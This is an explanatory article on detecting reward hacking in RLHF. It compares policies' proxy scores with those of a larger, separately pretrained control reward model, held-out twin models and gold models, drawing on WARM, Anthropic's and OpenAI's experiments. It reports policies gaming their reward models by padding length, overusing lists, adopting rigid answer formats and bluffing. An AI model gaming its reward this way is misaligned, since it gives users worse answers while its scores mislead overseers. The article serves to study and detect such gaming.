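# Using a larger, differently pretrained reward model to detect reward hacking

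## Reward models, policy training and reward hacking

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, summarisers and other language models. The reward model scores the language model's responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores contain errors, and the language model can raise its score by exploiting them without writing better responses. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimization. One way to check for it is to score the same responses with a control reward model, which is larger than the first, pretrained differently, and not used in the training.

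Reward models are used late in the training of a language model. The model is first pretrained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. It is then fine-tuned on examples of good responses that people wrote. The next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs people only to compare responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that RLHF uses comparisons instead of written examples because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct answer to imitate.

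### From preference pairs to a score

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues established OpenAI's approach to training reward models. They showed people a Reddit post with two summaries, asked which was better, and released 64,832 such comparisons. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already write summaries, added a new final layer that outputs a single number, and trained the whole model to predict the human choices.

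The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians described in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. The training loss for one labelled pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person actually made:

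loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores one summary 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will pick the first summary 82% of the time. If the labeller picked the first summary, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20, and the training step pushes the scores further apart. If the labeller picked the second, the loss is −log 0.18, or about 1.70, and the training step pushes the scores towards the opposite order, more than four times as hard. Training repeats this over all the pairs.

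The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both gives 12.0 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5 and the loss is still 0.20. The same holds for adding any constant C(x), which can differ for each prompt x. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) describe this as underdetermination, meaning that the preference data can't identify a unique reward model because r(x, y) + C(x) fits them exactly as well as r(x, y).

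So a score of 4.1 from one reward model can't be meaningfully compared with a 2.7 from another. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores so that the untrained policy averaged 0. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards 0. A single overall shift gives two reward models a common starting point, but it doesn't remove the constants that vary by prompt. Comparisons within one reward model are safer, because the constants cancel when it scores two sets of responses to the same prompts.

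### Two ways to optimise against the score

The policy is the language model being trained. Its training or selection maximises the score of a reward model, called the proxy reward model, or proxy, because it stands in for human judgement.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. (The usual algorithm is PPO, proximal policy optimization, which keeps each adjustment small.) Nearly everyone adds a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the version that Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity to maximise is

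R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_start(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y, π_start(y|x) is the same for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Take a response with a proxy score of 3.0 that the policy has become 100 times as likely to write. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.46 and counts for 2.54. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

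Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. The penalty only limits how far the policy can move to reach the reward model's errors and, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, does not correct them. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

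The other method, best-of-n, leaves the policy alone. For each prompt it draws n responses, scores them all with the proxy, and keeps the top one. This too shifts the distribution of outputs, and there is a standard estimate of how far:

KL ≈ log n − (n−1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the probability that a random response to a prompt gets a proxy score no higher than a given response's. For a single random sample, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n samples falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the best sample's density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the best sample's average value of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

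The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.64 with 4 samples, 1.84 with 16, and 5.91 with 1,000, so the divergence grows slowly as more samples are drawn. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which papers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound. It can be far too high, as in the paper's toy example of a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely. Best-of-n can at most pick the better output every time, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The error comes from drawing the same output twice. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the paper's bound on the error for n = 16 is below 0.0005. The formula is therefore fine for long free-form answers, but not for one-word answers.

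However, KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much optimisation reinforcement learning and best-of-n have done. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence for a similar amount of optimisation.

### What reward hacking looks like

Liu and colleagues define reward hacking by distinguishing the true usefulness of a response, which nobody observes directly, from the score the reward model has learned to give it. Hacking occurs when optimisation moves the policy towards responses that score highly without being correspondingly useful. This can happen even when the reward model is accurate on average, because optimisation selects high-scoring responses rather than typical ones. Among 64 candidate summaries, one may score highest because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or, often, for both reasons.

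Eisenstein and colleagues documented several cases of reward hacking in policies they trained on human preference data. In a dataset of conversations with a helpful assistant, about 8% of responses were lists. The rate was roughly the same among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels gave no visible reason to favour lists. After reinforcement learning against three of their five reward models, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In the summarisation training data, people had preferred slightly longer summaries, but a policy trained against the five reward models combined wrote summaries twice as long as before.

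Longer answers aren't necessarily a sign of reward hacking, which depends on whether quality rose along with the score. Stiennon and colleagues' policies learned to write longer summaries, and this explained part of their success with human readers. But after a correction for length, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

Padding has persisted as models have improved. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, identifies the exploitation of writing style, above all length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Adding words is one of the easiest ways for a policy to raise its score. *RLAR* (2026), which proposes a reward system that mixes learned scorers with rule-based checks, reports that policies trained on the verdicts of a GPT-5 judge wrote answers 30% longer than policies trained partly on rules.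 It also reports a more serious case of formulaic answering, in which policies trained against three ordinary reward models put every maths answer into the format that one benchmark asks for. These policies scored zero on another benchmark that required a different format, which the reward models had failed to enforce.

### Why the training score cannot reveal it

If the policy's average proxy score rises from 1.0 to 3.0 during a run, the answers may be better, or they may be the old answers with padding and bullet points. Training searches for whatever raises this score, so the rise shows that the optimiser is working but doesn't distinguish between the two cases. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), optimising a fixed reward model almost always improves the score from that model, while the true quality improves at first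 and then often starts to fall.

Recent experiments show the same split with other kinds of reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. When the checker was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini, the reward it gave rose sharply, while the reward from a panel of stronger models improved much less and levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark not used in training, this policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a starker split in a small model that handles images and text. Its training reward climbed steadily while an independent assessment of the same outputs fell.

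A less serious example occurred in OpenAI's production models, which mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality. The signal scored outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI does not specify whether it came from a trained reward model. No training metric spiked, and the investigation began because users complained about the model's manner.

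The obvious remedy is to have people read the outputs. Liu and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, but say it is expensive and hard to scale. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error on how often people prefer one policy to another is about 3 percentage points either way. A training run may leave dozens of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy at successive stages. Collecting 1,000 comparisons for each of 60 checkpoints, from one run with one value of β, would take 60,000 labels, nearly as many as Stiennon and colleagues released in their whole dataset. Human labeling can also be slow. When OpenAI collected labels during training in its early work on fine-tuning GPT-2, each label took about 30 minutes to come back, and the company often discovered drops in label quality only after the run had finished.

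### A second scorer

Since people cannot read everything, researchers use automatic stand-ins, and three kinds come up often enough to need names.

A gold reward model is one whose scores researchers treat as the truth in an experiment. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to label the pairs on which they trained their smaller proxies, so its scores were correct by definition. Having a gold model makes hacking easy to measure in the laboratory, but a developer working from real human preferences doesn't have one.

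A pairwise judge is a person or a prompted language model that reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, without scoring either individually. Eisenstein and colleagues used a large language model as a pairwise judge and showed it each pair in both orders, because such judges can favour whichever response comes first.

A control reward model scores each response, as the proxy does, but neither policy training nor best-of-n selection uses its scores. The name comes from *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), which tracked a "control reward" from a model that was larger than its proxies and pretrained separately. A better answer should raise both scores. If padding raises the proxy's score only because of an error specific to the proxy, the control's score should rise little or fall. If the two models share the error, both scores rise and the control does not reveal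 the hack.

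## How a control reward model was used in the WARM experiments

The WARM paper used the control reward model to compare policies trained against different proxies by scoring them all on one scale. Ramé and colleagues had devised a new kind of proxy, the weight averaged reward model (WARM), and wanted to know whether policies trained against it hack less than policies trained against ordinary proxies. They couldn't use the proxies' own scores for this comparison, because each proxy has its own zero point and tends to overrate the policy that has spent thousands of steps exploiting it.

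### What WARM does

To build a WARM proxy, a developer fine-tunes M copies of one pretrained language model into reward models and averages their weights. With two copies, a parameter that is 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other becomes 0.3 in the merged model. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single copy. An ensemble, the older method, keeps all M models and averages their scores, so the compute it needs grows with M. The copies have to differ, or averaging would change nothing. Ramé and colleagues therefore varied the order of the training data, the learning rate, the dropout rate (the share of the network randomly switched off at each training step) and the checkpoint from which each copy started. They trained ten copies, ranked them by accuracy on a set of test pairs, and averaged the best 2, the best 6 or all 10.

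Averaging weights doesn't work for two networks trained from scratch, but WARM can average its ten reward models because they all start from the same pretrained model and stay close to it during fine-tuning. The ten models may also have inherited the same mistakes from that pretrained model, so none of them is much use as an independent check on the others when trying to detect reward hacking.

The paper includes a simplified mathematical model of which errors weight averaging removes. Suppose each training run learns to use some feature of the text with probability p. That feature has weight p in a large ensemble but p² in a large weight average, because the averaging happens twice, once in the part of the network that detects the feature and once in the final layer that turns it into a score. A feature that 90% of runs learn drops from 0.9 to 0.81, while one that only 10% learn drops from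 0.1 to 0.01. Weight averaging therefore nearly removes features that few runs learn, but keeps those that all runs learn. Ramé and colleagues give summary length as an example. If every model relies mainly on length, the merged model probably will too.

### The data and the models

The task was to summarise Reddit posts from a dataset released by Stiennon and colleagues. The dataset contains 123,000 posts, of which about 5% were set aside for validation, and variants of GPT-3 wrote the candidate summaries. Ramé and colleagues used PaLM-L, a large Google language model, to label the preferred summaries instead of using human choices. They prompted it to reason step by step and then pick the better summary, and they ran each pair in both orders.

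The WARM paper acknowledges that human labels would have been ideal and says PaLM-L was chosen because it was cheaper. The labelling method comes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which trained some policies on AI labels and others on human labels, and found that people preferred the two kinds of policy at similar rates across three text-generation tasks. That is decent evidence that AI labels produce good policies, but weaker evidence that PaLM-L and a person would agree about any particular pair of responses. The WARM results are therefore best read as measuring departures from PaLM-L's preferences, and only indirectly from human preferences.

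The proxy reward models were PaLM-XXS models, a small size in the same family. Each was first trained for up to 12,000 steps to write summaries, using the preferred summaries in the dataset, and then for another 10,000 steps to score them.

The control was a PaLM-XS model, which the paper describes in two sentences. It reached 80.1% accuracy on a separate test set, and it could detect hacking because it had "a larger architecture and a disjoint pretraining" compared with the proxies. A reader asked on the paper's page at Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and discussing papers) how the control reward was calculated. One of the WARM researchers replied that the control is also a reward model, "trained on the same dataset". The paper's appendix gives the learning rates, dropout rates and step counts for the proxies but not for the control.

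According to slides by Ramé and colleagues, the labeller had 340 billion parameters, the policy had 8 billion and each proxy had 1 billion. The slides don't list the control, but the paper calls both the policy and the control PaLM-XS, so the control probably also had about 8 billion parameters, eight times as many as a proxy.

| | Proxies | Control | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Scoring summaries of Reddit posts | Scoring summaries of Reddit posts | Yes |
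| Preference dataset | Reddit TL;DR, with summaries by GPT-3 variants | The same dataset | Yes |
| Labeller | Prompted PaLM-L | Prompted PaLM-L | Yes |
| Model family | PaLM | PaLM | Yes |
| Size | PaLM-XXS, about 1 billion parameters | PaLM-XS, probably about 8 billion | No |
| Pretraining | One pretrained model for all the proxies | "Disjoint" from that of the proxies | No |
| Role in policy training | Supplies the score that the policy maximises | None | No |

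The paper doesn't specify whether "disjoint" means that the two models learned from different text or only that they had separate pretraining runs, possibly on the same text. Different text would be a much bigger difference, since models of different sizes always need separate runs: the weights of a 1-billion-parameter network don't fit into an 8-billion-parameter one. The shared rows matter too, because a control that learned from the same labels can learn the same mistakes.

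The policy is also a PaLM-XS model. The paper states that it started from a model fine-tuned to write summaries, but not whether that model and the control came from the same pretrained checkpoint. "Disjoint" describes only how the control relates to the proxies. If the control and the policy share a checkpoint, the control might overrate phrasings the policy tends to produce. I expect this would distort the absolute scores more than the comparison between proxies, since every policy in the comparison had the same starting point.

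### Control scores during reinforcement learning

Each reinforcement learning run started from the same policy but used a different proxy. The main comparison used six proxies: the two best individual reward models, an ensemble of those two, and WARM with M = 2, 6 and 10. The training algorithm was a version of REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO. A second PaLM-XS model predicted the reward, and each update depended on how far a summary's reward was above or below that prediction. The runs also used a KL penalty, whose strength is written α in the paper and β in the earlier formula.

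The control reward model scored summaries from the policy as training went on, but it played no part in the training itself. Each average score gave one point on a curve. Ramé and colleagues plotted each curve twice, against the number of training steps and against the KL divergence from the starting policy. The plot against steps shows how long a developer can train before the control score starts to drop. The plot against KL shows what control score each proxy reaches at a given KL divergence, which is a fairer comparison if one proxy simply makes the policy move away from its starting point faster.

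In these runs the control score rose at first and then collapsed. The main plots with clean labels cover about 8,000 steps and KL values up to about 1,000, and the control scores range from roughly 3 to 11. Averaging more reward models raised the control score and delayed the collapse. The WARM policies also reached higher control scores at the same KL, so slower movement away from the initial policy doesn't fully explain their advantage.

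The ensemble of two is the most informative comparison because it contains the same two reward models as WARM with M = 2 and differs only in how it combines them. The policy trained against the ensemble began hacking early, and its control scores were significantly lower than those of the WARM policy. Ramé and colleagues didn't test a larger ensemble, because of the compute it would have required. WARM with M = 6 beat an ensemble of 2, but we don't know how it would compare with an ensemble of 6.

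They then repeated the experiment with 25% of the preference labels swapped, to imitate careless labelling. WARM again did better, but the control scores peaked at around 7. The runs with swapped labels used a stronger penalty than the main runs, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. A separate set of runs with clean labels and the same stronger penalty reached about 10, which suggests that the bad labels caused much of the drop in scores, although those runs also lasted longer. The paper doesn't specify whether the control was retrained on the swapped labels. If it was trained only on the clean labels, it had an advantage over the proxies that it lacked in the main runs.

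### The effect of the KL penalty

Ramé and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty, using α = 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01. A weaker penalty let the policy drift further and made the collapse deeper:

| Penalty strength α | Length of plotted runs | KL reached, roughly | Lowest control scores, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8,000 steps | 2,000 | −7.5 |
| 0.003 (main experiment) | 8,000 steps | 1,000 | 3 |
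| 0.01 | 17,500 steps | 700 | 2 |

These figures are approximate because they come from the ranges of the plots, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is large. With the weakest penalty, the control score fell about ten points lower than with the strongest, in less than half as many steps.

At a KL of 500, the penalty lowers the average proxy score by about 0.5 points if α is 0.001, 1.5 points if it is 0.003, and 5 points if it is 0.01. Under the weakest penalty, a policy therefore benefits from drifting that far once it finds an error that raises its proxy score by more than 0.5 points. Under the strongest penalty, the same drift has to raise the score by more than 5 points.

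A strong penalty can also stop the policy from learning things that would improve its summaries. Ramé and colleagues found that the best α was lower for WARM than for a single reward model. WARM allowed more optimisation before the control score fell, so the policy could benefit from moving further from its starting point. A developer who switches to a better proxy but keeps the old α will therefore probably underestimate the improvement.

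The control reward model also helped to choose a checkpoint. According to the slides by Ramé and colleagues, 3,500 steps was the best stopping point by control score for WARM with M = 6, and they used the policy from that step as the reference in later comparisons. In pairwise comparisons judged by PaLM-L, it won 79.4% of the time against the reference policy trained against the best single reward model.

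Choosing a checkpoint this way mildly optimises against the control. The highest of 50 noisy averages is likely to be a little too high, for the same reason that the best of 50 samples by proxy score is likely to be overrated. With only a few dozen checkpoints to choose from, the effect should be small compared with that of thousands of training steps, but it is still a good reason to have a different judge confirm the choice, as Ramé and colleagues did.

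### What the missing proxy scores leave open

In both the January 2024 paper and the final version that Ramé and colleagues published at ICML, the reward curves show only the control's scores, not the proxy's. This is a weakness in the evidence, because hacking means that the proxy score rises without a matching improvement, and the plots don't show whether the proxy score rose.

The control score could also fall because of instability rather than reward hacking. Reinforcement learning sometimes breaks down, and the policy starts producing garbage that any reward model would score low. In that case, the proxy score would fall along with the control score.

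The collapse came later when only the proxy changed, but this doesn't fully settle whether WARM reduced reward hacking or instability. Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging makes the reward smoother, meaning that small changes in the text cause smaller jumps in the score, and that smooth rewards make reinforcement learning more stable. One would therefore expect a later collapse if WARM reduced either hacking or instability.

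I think hacking is the more likely explanation for most of the fall, because training directly optimizes the proxy score, and hacking would make the control score climb and then drop. A proxy curve would have let readers check this directly. It would have taken almost no extra work, since the training algorithm already computes the proxy score of every summary.

Because the proxy curves are missing, readers also can't tell how much hacking there was. Suppose the control score rose by 3 points from the start of training, and the two scores were on comparable scales. If the proxy score rose by 6 points, half of that gain would also appear in the control score. If it rose by 3.5, nearly all of it would. The published control curve would be identical in both cases. The control curves do support ranking the proxies by the control score their policies reached and by how long it lasted, which is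 mostly what Ramé and colleagues wanted them for.

### Best-of-n selection

In the best-of-n experiments, Ramé and colleagues used each proxy to select from the same n summaries of each post, then scored the selected summaries with the same control.

In one version of the experiment, a PaLM policy wrote 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts (120,000 in total). In the other, a policy based on T5, an older Google model with a different architecture, wrote 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts (a million in total). The KL divergence reaches about 1.2 in the PaLM version and 5.9 in the T5 version, by the standard formula.

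The main plots show each proxy's advantage over the best individual reward model. In a made-up example, four summaries of one post have control scores of 4.0, 5.2, 4.6 and 3.9. The individual reward model picks the third summary and WARM picks the second, so WARM's advantage on this post is 5.2 − 4.6 = 0.6. If both had picked the same summary, the advantage would be zero, whatever that summary's control score. Each point on the plot is the average advantage over all the posts.

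Both proxies select from the same pool, so sampling luck affects them equally. Prompt-specific constants also cancel because both summaries are of the same post.

WARM did consistently better than the individual reward models and the ensemble of two, and WARM with M = 6 did better than with M = 2. The advantages were small. With clean labels, they reached roughly 0.14 points for the PaLM policy and 0.35 for the T5 policy, on control scores that ranged from about 3 to 7. With a quarter of the labels swapped, the advantages grew to roughly 0.25 and 0.6.

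Measuring a small advantage takes many posts. If the advantage on a single post had a standard deviation of 1 point, the average would have a standard error of about 0.03 over 1,000 posts and about 0.008 over 15,000. Either sample would be enough to detect an advantage of 0.14, but the larger one helps in comparing two versions of WARM, where the difference might be only a few hundredths of a point.

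On the T5 summaries with clean labels, the individual reward model ranked second for test accuracy selected summaries with better control scores than the one ranked first. This is a reason to be wary of picking a proxy by its test accuracy.

WARM's lead in best-of-n doesn't depend on the control and the policy sharing a checkpoint. A T5 policy can't have come from a PaLM-XS checkpoint, and WARM still scored higher under the control in the T5 version. The collapse in reinforcement learning can't be checked in this way, because all of those policies were PaLM-XS.

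### Why best-of-n did not collapse

According to the pairwise judge, best-of-n results on the T5 summaries kept improving as n rose to 1,000. Best-of-n showed no collapse like the one in reinforcement learning, and Ramé and colleagues conclude that it limits reward hacking by comparison.

Best-of-n can only choose among summaries that the starting policy wrote. If the proxy gives a high score to a bizarre string of text that the policy would write once in a billion attempts, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly not contain it. Reinforcement learning can reach such a string in stages, because each update makes high-scoring summaries more likely and the updated policy writes the next batch.

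I wouldn't conclude from this that best-of-n is safe at any n, because a thousand samples is much less optimisation than thousands of training steps. The experiments also used different policies, with PaLM-XS for reinforcement learning and T5 for the largest best-of-n test, so the method wasn't the only difference. Best-of-n is still a sensible place to start for a team with a new control reward model, since it needs no policy training and the same pool of summaries can test any number of proxies.

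### When the control labels the data

In the main experiments, the control reward model could be wrong because, like the proxies, it was trained on PaLM-L's labels. In one side experiment, Ramé and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues and made the control a gold reward model, meaning its scores were correct by definition. They used it to label the training pairs, trained new PaLM-XXS proxies on those labels, and scored the selected summaries with the same control.

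WARM again did better than the individual reward models and the ensemble. The ranking was the same whether the control imperfectly approximated the preferences behind the data or was the source of those preferences. This makes it less likely that WARM's lead in best-of-n came from a mistake in the control.

But the side experiment covered only best-of-n selection from T5 summaries. Ramé and colleagues didn't train any policy in it, so it can't confirm the collapse. They also found that labels from the control changed how much the proxies differed from one another, and WARM relies on those differences. For that reason they preferred the setup with PaLM-L's labels, which they considered more realistic. That setup is also closer to the situation of an ordinary developer, who has no gold reward model.

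### A procedure for another team

The steps below follow the WARM experiments and fill in some gaps, mainly by recording the proxy score at every checkpoint and where each model came from.

1. Collect pairs of responses for the task and have people or a prompted language model label them. If a language model does the labelling, show it each pair in both orders. Keep some prompts out of the training data, and fix a set of these, ideally 1,000 or more, for scoring the policy later.

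2. Train the proxy on the labelled pairs. To compare several proxies, train them all on the same pairs.

3. Train the control on the same pairs, starting from a larger model with different pretraining. Write down which pretrained checkpoint each model came from, including the policy, and what is known about the text each one learned from. Then freeze the control.

4. Test the proxy and the control on labelled pairs that resemble what the policy will write. Ramé and colleagues built a test set of 92,000 pairs from the outputs of several PaLM-XS policies, some with only pretraining, others with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and sampled at high temperature to get variety.

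5. Try best-of-n first. Generate a pool of responses from the starting policy, let each proxy select from the same pool at several values of n, and score the selected responses with the control. If the control score already falls as n grows, the proxy or the control needs attention before any reinforcement learning.

6. Have the starting policy answer the fixed prompts, and record its average score from the proxy and from the control. All later changes are measured from these two numbers.

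7. Train the policy against the proxy alone, with a KL penalty, and save checkpoints at regular intervals. Continue one run well past the point where you would normally stop, because a short run may end before the control score turns.

8. Have each checkpoint answer the fixed prompts with the same sampling settings. Record the average proxy score without the KL penalty, the average control score, the KL divergence from the starting policy and the average response length.

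9. Plot the proxy and control scores together, once against training steps and once against KL.

10. Repeat with at least one weaker and one stronger penalty. When comparing proxies, give each the chance to do well at its own best penalty.

11. Choose a checkpoint by control score, and have a person or a prompted language model compare its responses with those of an earlier and a later checkpoint. The judge should not be the control, which has already had its say in the choice.

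## Held-out and gold reward models: the other designs

The control in the WARM experiments was trained on the same labelled pairs as the proxies, so it could pick up the same mistakes from the labels. An older design from Anthropic instead trains two models of the same type on different pairs. Researchers at OpenAI used a large gold reward model to generate all the labels.

### Splitting the preference data

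In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to know how long they could train a policy before it started exploiting its reward model. To avoid collecting new human labels for every checkpoint, they split their existing comparisons 50:50 and trained a separate reward model, which they call a preference model (PM), on each half. They trained the policy against the "train PM", which was the proxy, and used the "test PM" only to score the policy's responses. The two PMs differed only in their training data.

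The method adapts the usual practice of testing a model on data it hasn't seen. Suppose there are 1,000 phrases that people don't care about, and in each half of the data, each phrase appears in only one of the two responses in 12 pairs. By chance, about 73 of the phrases will be in the preferred response at least 9 times out of 12 in the first half, and the proxy, which is trained on that half, may learn to reward them. Only about 5 of those 73 will do as well in the second half, which is used to train the twin. A policy that fills its answers with the other 68 phrases will therefore raise the proxy's score but not the twin's.

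Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against the same 52B proxy; in the other, each trained against a proxy of its own size. Test preference models of all seven sizes scored every policy throughout training. The KL penalty usually lowered a policy's reward by less than 0.1 points, so it did little to limit hacking.

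The proxy's and the twin's scores were always close early in training but eventually diverged, with the twin's lower. In the main example, this happened after about 150,000 training samples. Bai and colleagues concluded that a reward model becomes easier to exploit as the policy reaches higher scores. The twin's score can still rise after the two diverge, only more slowly than the proxy's, so the gap alone doesn't show that the policy got worse.

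They also concluded that larger reward models are more robust. The best evidence is that policies trained against small proxies eventually got poor scores from the 52B test PM, while policies of the same sizes trained against the 52B proxy did better. However, the 52B test PM probably started from the same pretrained model as the 52B proxy. If they shared some errors, the test PM would have scored the policies trained against that proxy too highly. Some of the runs with small models also became unstable and ended early.

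Their other evidence is weaker. After 200,000 samples, larger test PMs gave bigger score differences between small and large policies, which Bai and colleagues took as a sign of robustness. But in the Bradley-Terry model, a bigger score difference means a more confident prediction, which can still be wrong.

Some of these combinations come close to the WARM control. When a 52B test PM scores a policy trained against a 13M proxy, the test PM is larger than the proxy, comes from a separate pretraining run, and was also trained on different labels.

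### What the twins share

Bai and colleagues warned that their experiments were "not conclusive", because the two reward models might have "correlated robustness failures". Both halves of the data came from the same labelling process, and reward models of the same size would normally start from the same pretrained model. If labellers tend to prefer confident answers, both halves will contain that preference and both models will learn it.

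One of their test items shows how this could happen. In one response, the assistant admits it doesn't know the answer and suggests using Google. In the other, it claims to have searched Google and gives a well-written answer with subtle errors. Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the response with the false claim. A person wrote both responses, so they may have been unlike anything in the training data. But a policy that learned to bluff like this could raise both the proxy's score and the twin's.

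A formula from Gao and colleagues helps show how much a twin can miss. In their simplest case, the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses by proxy score then raises quality and noise in proportion to their variances. The noise can be divided into errors that the twin shares and errors that only the proxy makes. If quality has a variance of 1 and each kind of error has a variance of 0.5, a 2-point rise in the proxy score consists of 1 point of real improvement, 0.5 of shared error and 0.5 of the proxy's own error. The twin's score rises by 1.5 points, so the gap between the two scores reveals only half of the proxy's 1-point overestimate. If the twin shared all the errors, the two scores would rise equally and there would be no gap.

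Splitting the data also means that each model trains on only half the pairs. According to the accuracy formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness data, halving the dataset lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The more awkward problem is that a developer will usually want to train the final proxy on all the pairs, which leaves no unused half to check it with.

A twin has one advantage over asking people, because it scores exactly the same responses as the proxy. When Bai and colleagues later had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy, the reward model's predicted ratings were much higher than the ratings based on people's choices. A significant part of the gap arose because the crowdworkers chatted with the policies over several turns, while the reward model had scored single replies to conversations that other models had written. A gap between a proxy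 and its twin can't come from a difference in conversations.

### The same test with best-of-n

*Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) reports a twin test that did not involve training a policy. Two reward models with 3 billion parameters each were trained on separate sets of 10,000 pairs. A smaller language model wrote 256 responses to each of 100 prompts. Model A picked the best of n responses, and model B scored that response. The gap between their scores widened as n grew, and swapping the two models' roles made no difference. Some gap is unavoidable, because the response model A scores highest is often one it overrates.

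Go and colleagues used the test to compare ordinary reward models with a new kind, the compositional preference model. A language model first rates each response on 13 features, such as readability and factuality. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings, and in some cases the response's length, into one score. Twin compositional models gave much closer scores than ordinary twins did, even at n = 256.

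Agreement between the two compositional twins doesn't tell us much about reward hacking, because both get their ratings from the same language model. Only the weights on those ratings, 14 at most, depend on the labelled pairs. If the language model mistakes a confident tone for factuality, both twins will have the same error and still agree. Go and colleagues describe the test more narrowly, as a measure of how much a reward model depends on its particular training data.

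Better evidence for the compositional model came from using Claude 2 as a pairwise judge. On one dataset, Claude 2 preferred the best of 16 responses to a random one 74% of the time when a compositional model chose the best, and 59% of the time when an ordinary reward model built on the same language model did. A separate test for overoptimization used publicly available reward models to label the training data and serve as the ground truth.

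### Letting a reward model define the truth

That last test follows the gold design of Gao and colleagues, whose gold model was a 6B reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used a policy to generate pairs of responses to the same prompts, and in 100,000 of these pairs they labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the labelled pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2B policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked its proxy and gold scores. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

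They give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12M proxy chose from more and more responses by the 1.2B policy:

| Responses to choose from | Answer chosen | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A description of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado answer is a clear case of reward hacking, with a high proxy score and a low gold score. Most people would say the answer is a sponge, but the gold model scores the pothole higher. The pothole is therefore the better answer within the experiment, because the gold model's score is the target.

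Researchers still use this design because it provides unlimited consistent labels at low cost. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that a small proxy trained on a large gold model's labels resembles a large proxy trained on human judgements. Their method retrains the proxy during the run, giving more weight to pairs that resemble the policy's current outputs. With an 8B gold model and a small summarisation policy, it had a 73.6% win rate against reference summaries, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. When they replaced the gold model with GPT-4.1 nano for both labelling and judging, the win rates were 70.4% and 57.0%. The advantage therefore didn't depend on one gold model, although neither experiment involved people.

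The choice of labeller can also determine whether overoptimization appears. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, found overoptimization with human labels and with a varied set of noisy simulated labellers, but not with simple GPT-4 labels. Gao and colleagues found strong overoptimization even with noiseless labels, perhaps because their proxies were all smaller than the gold model and couldn't copy it exactly.

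### Where the gold score peaks

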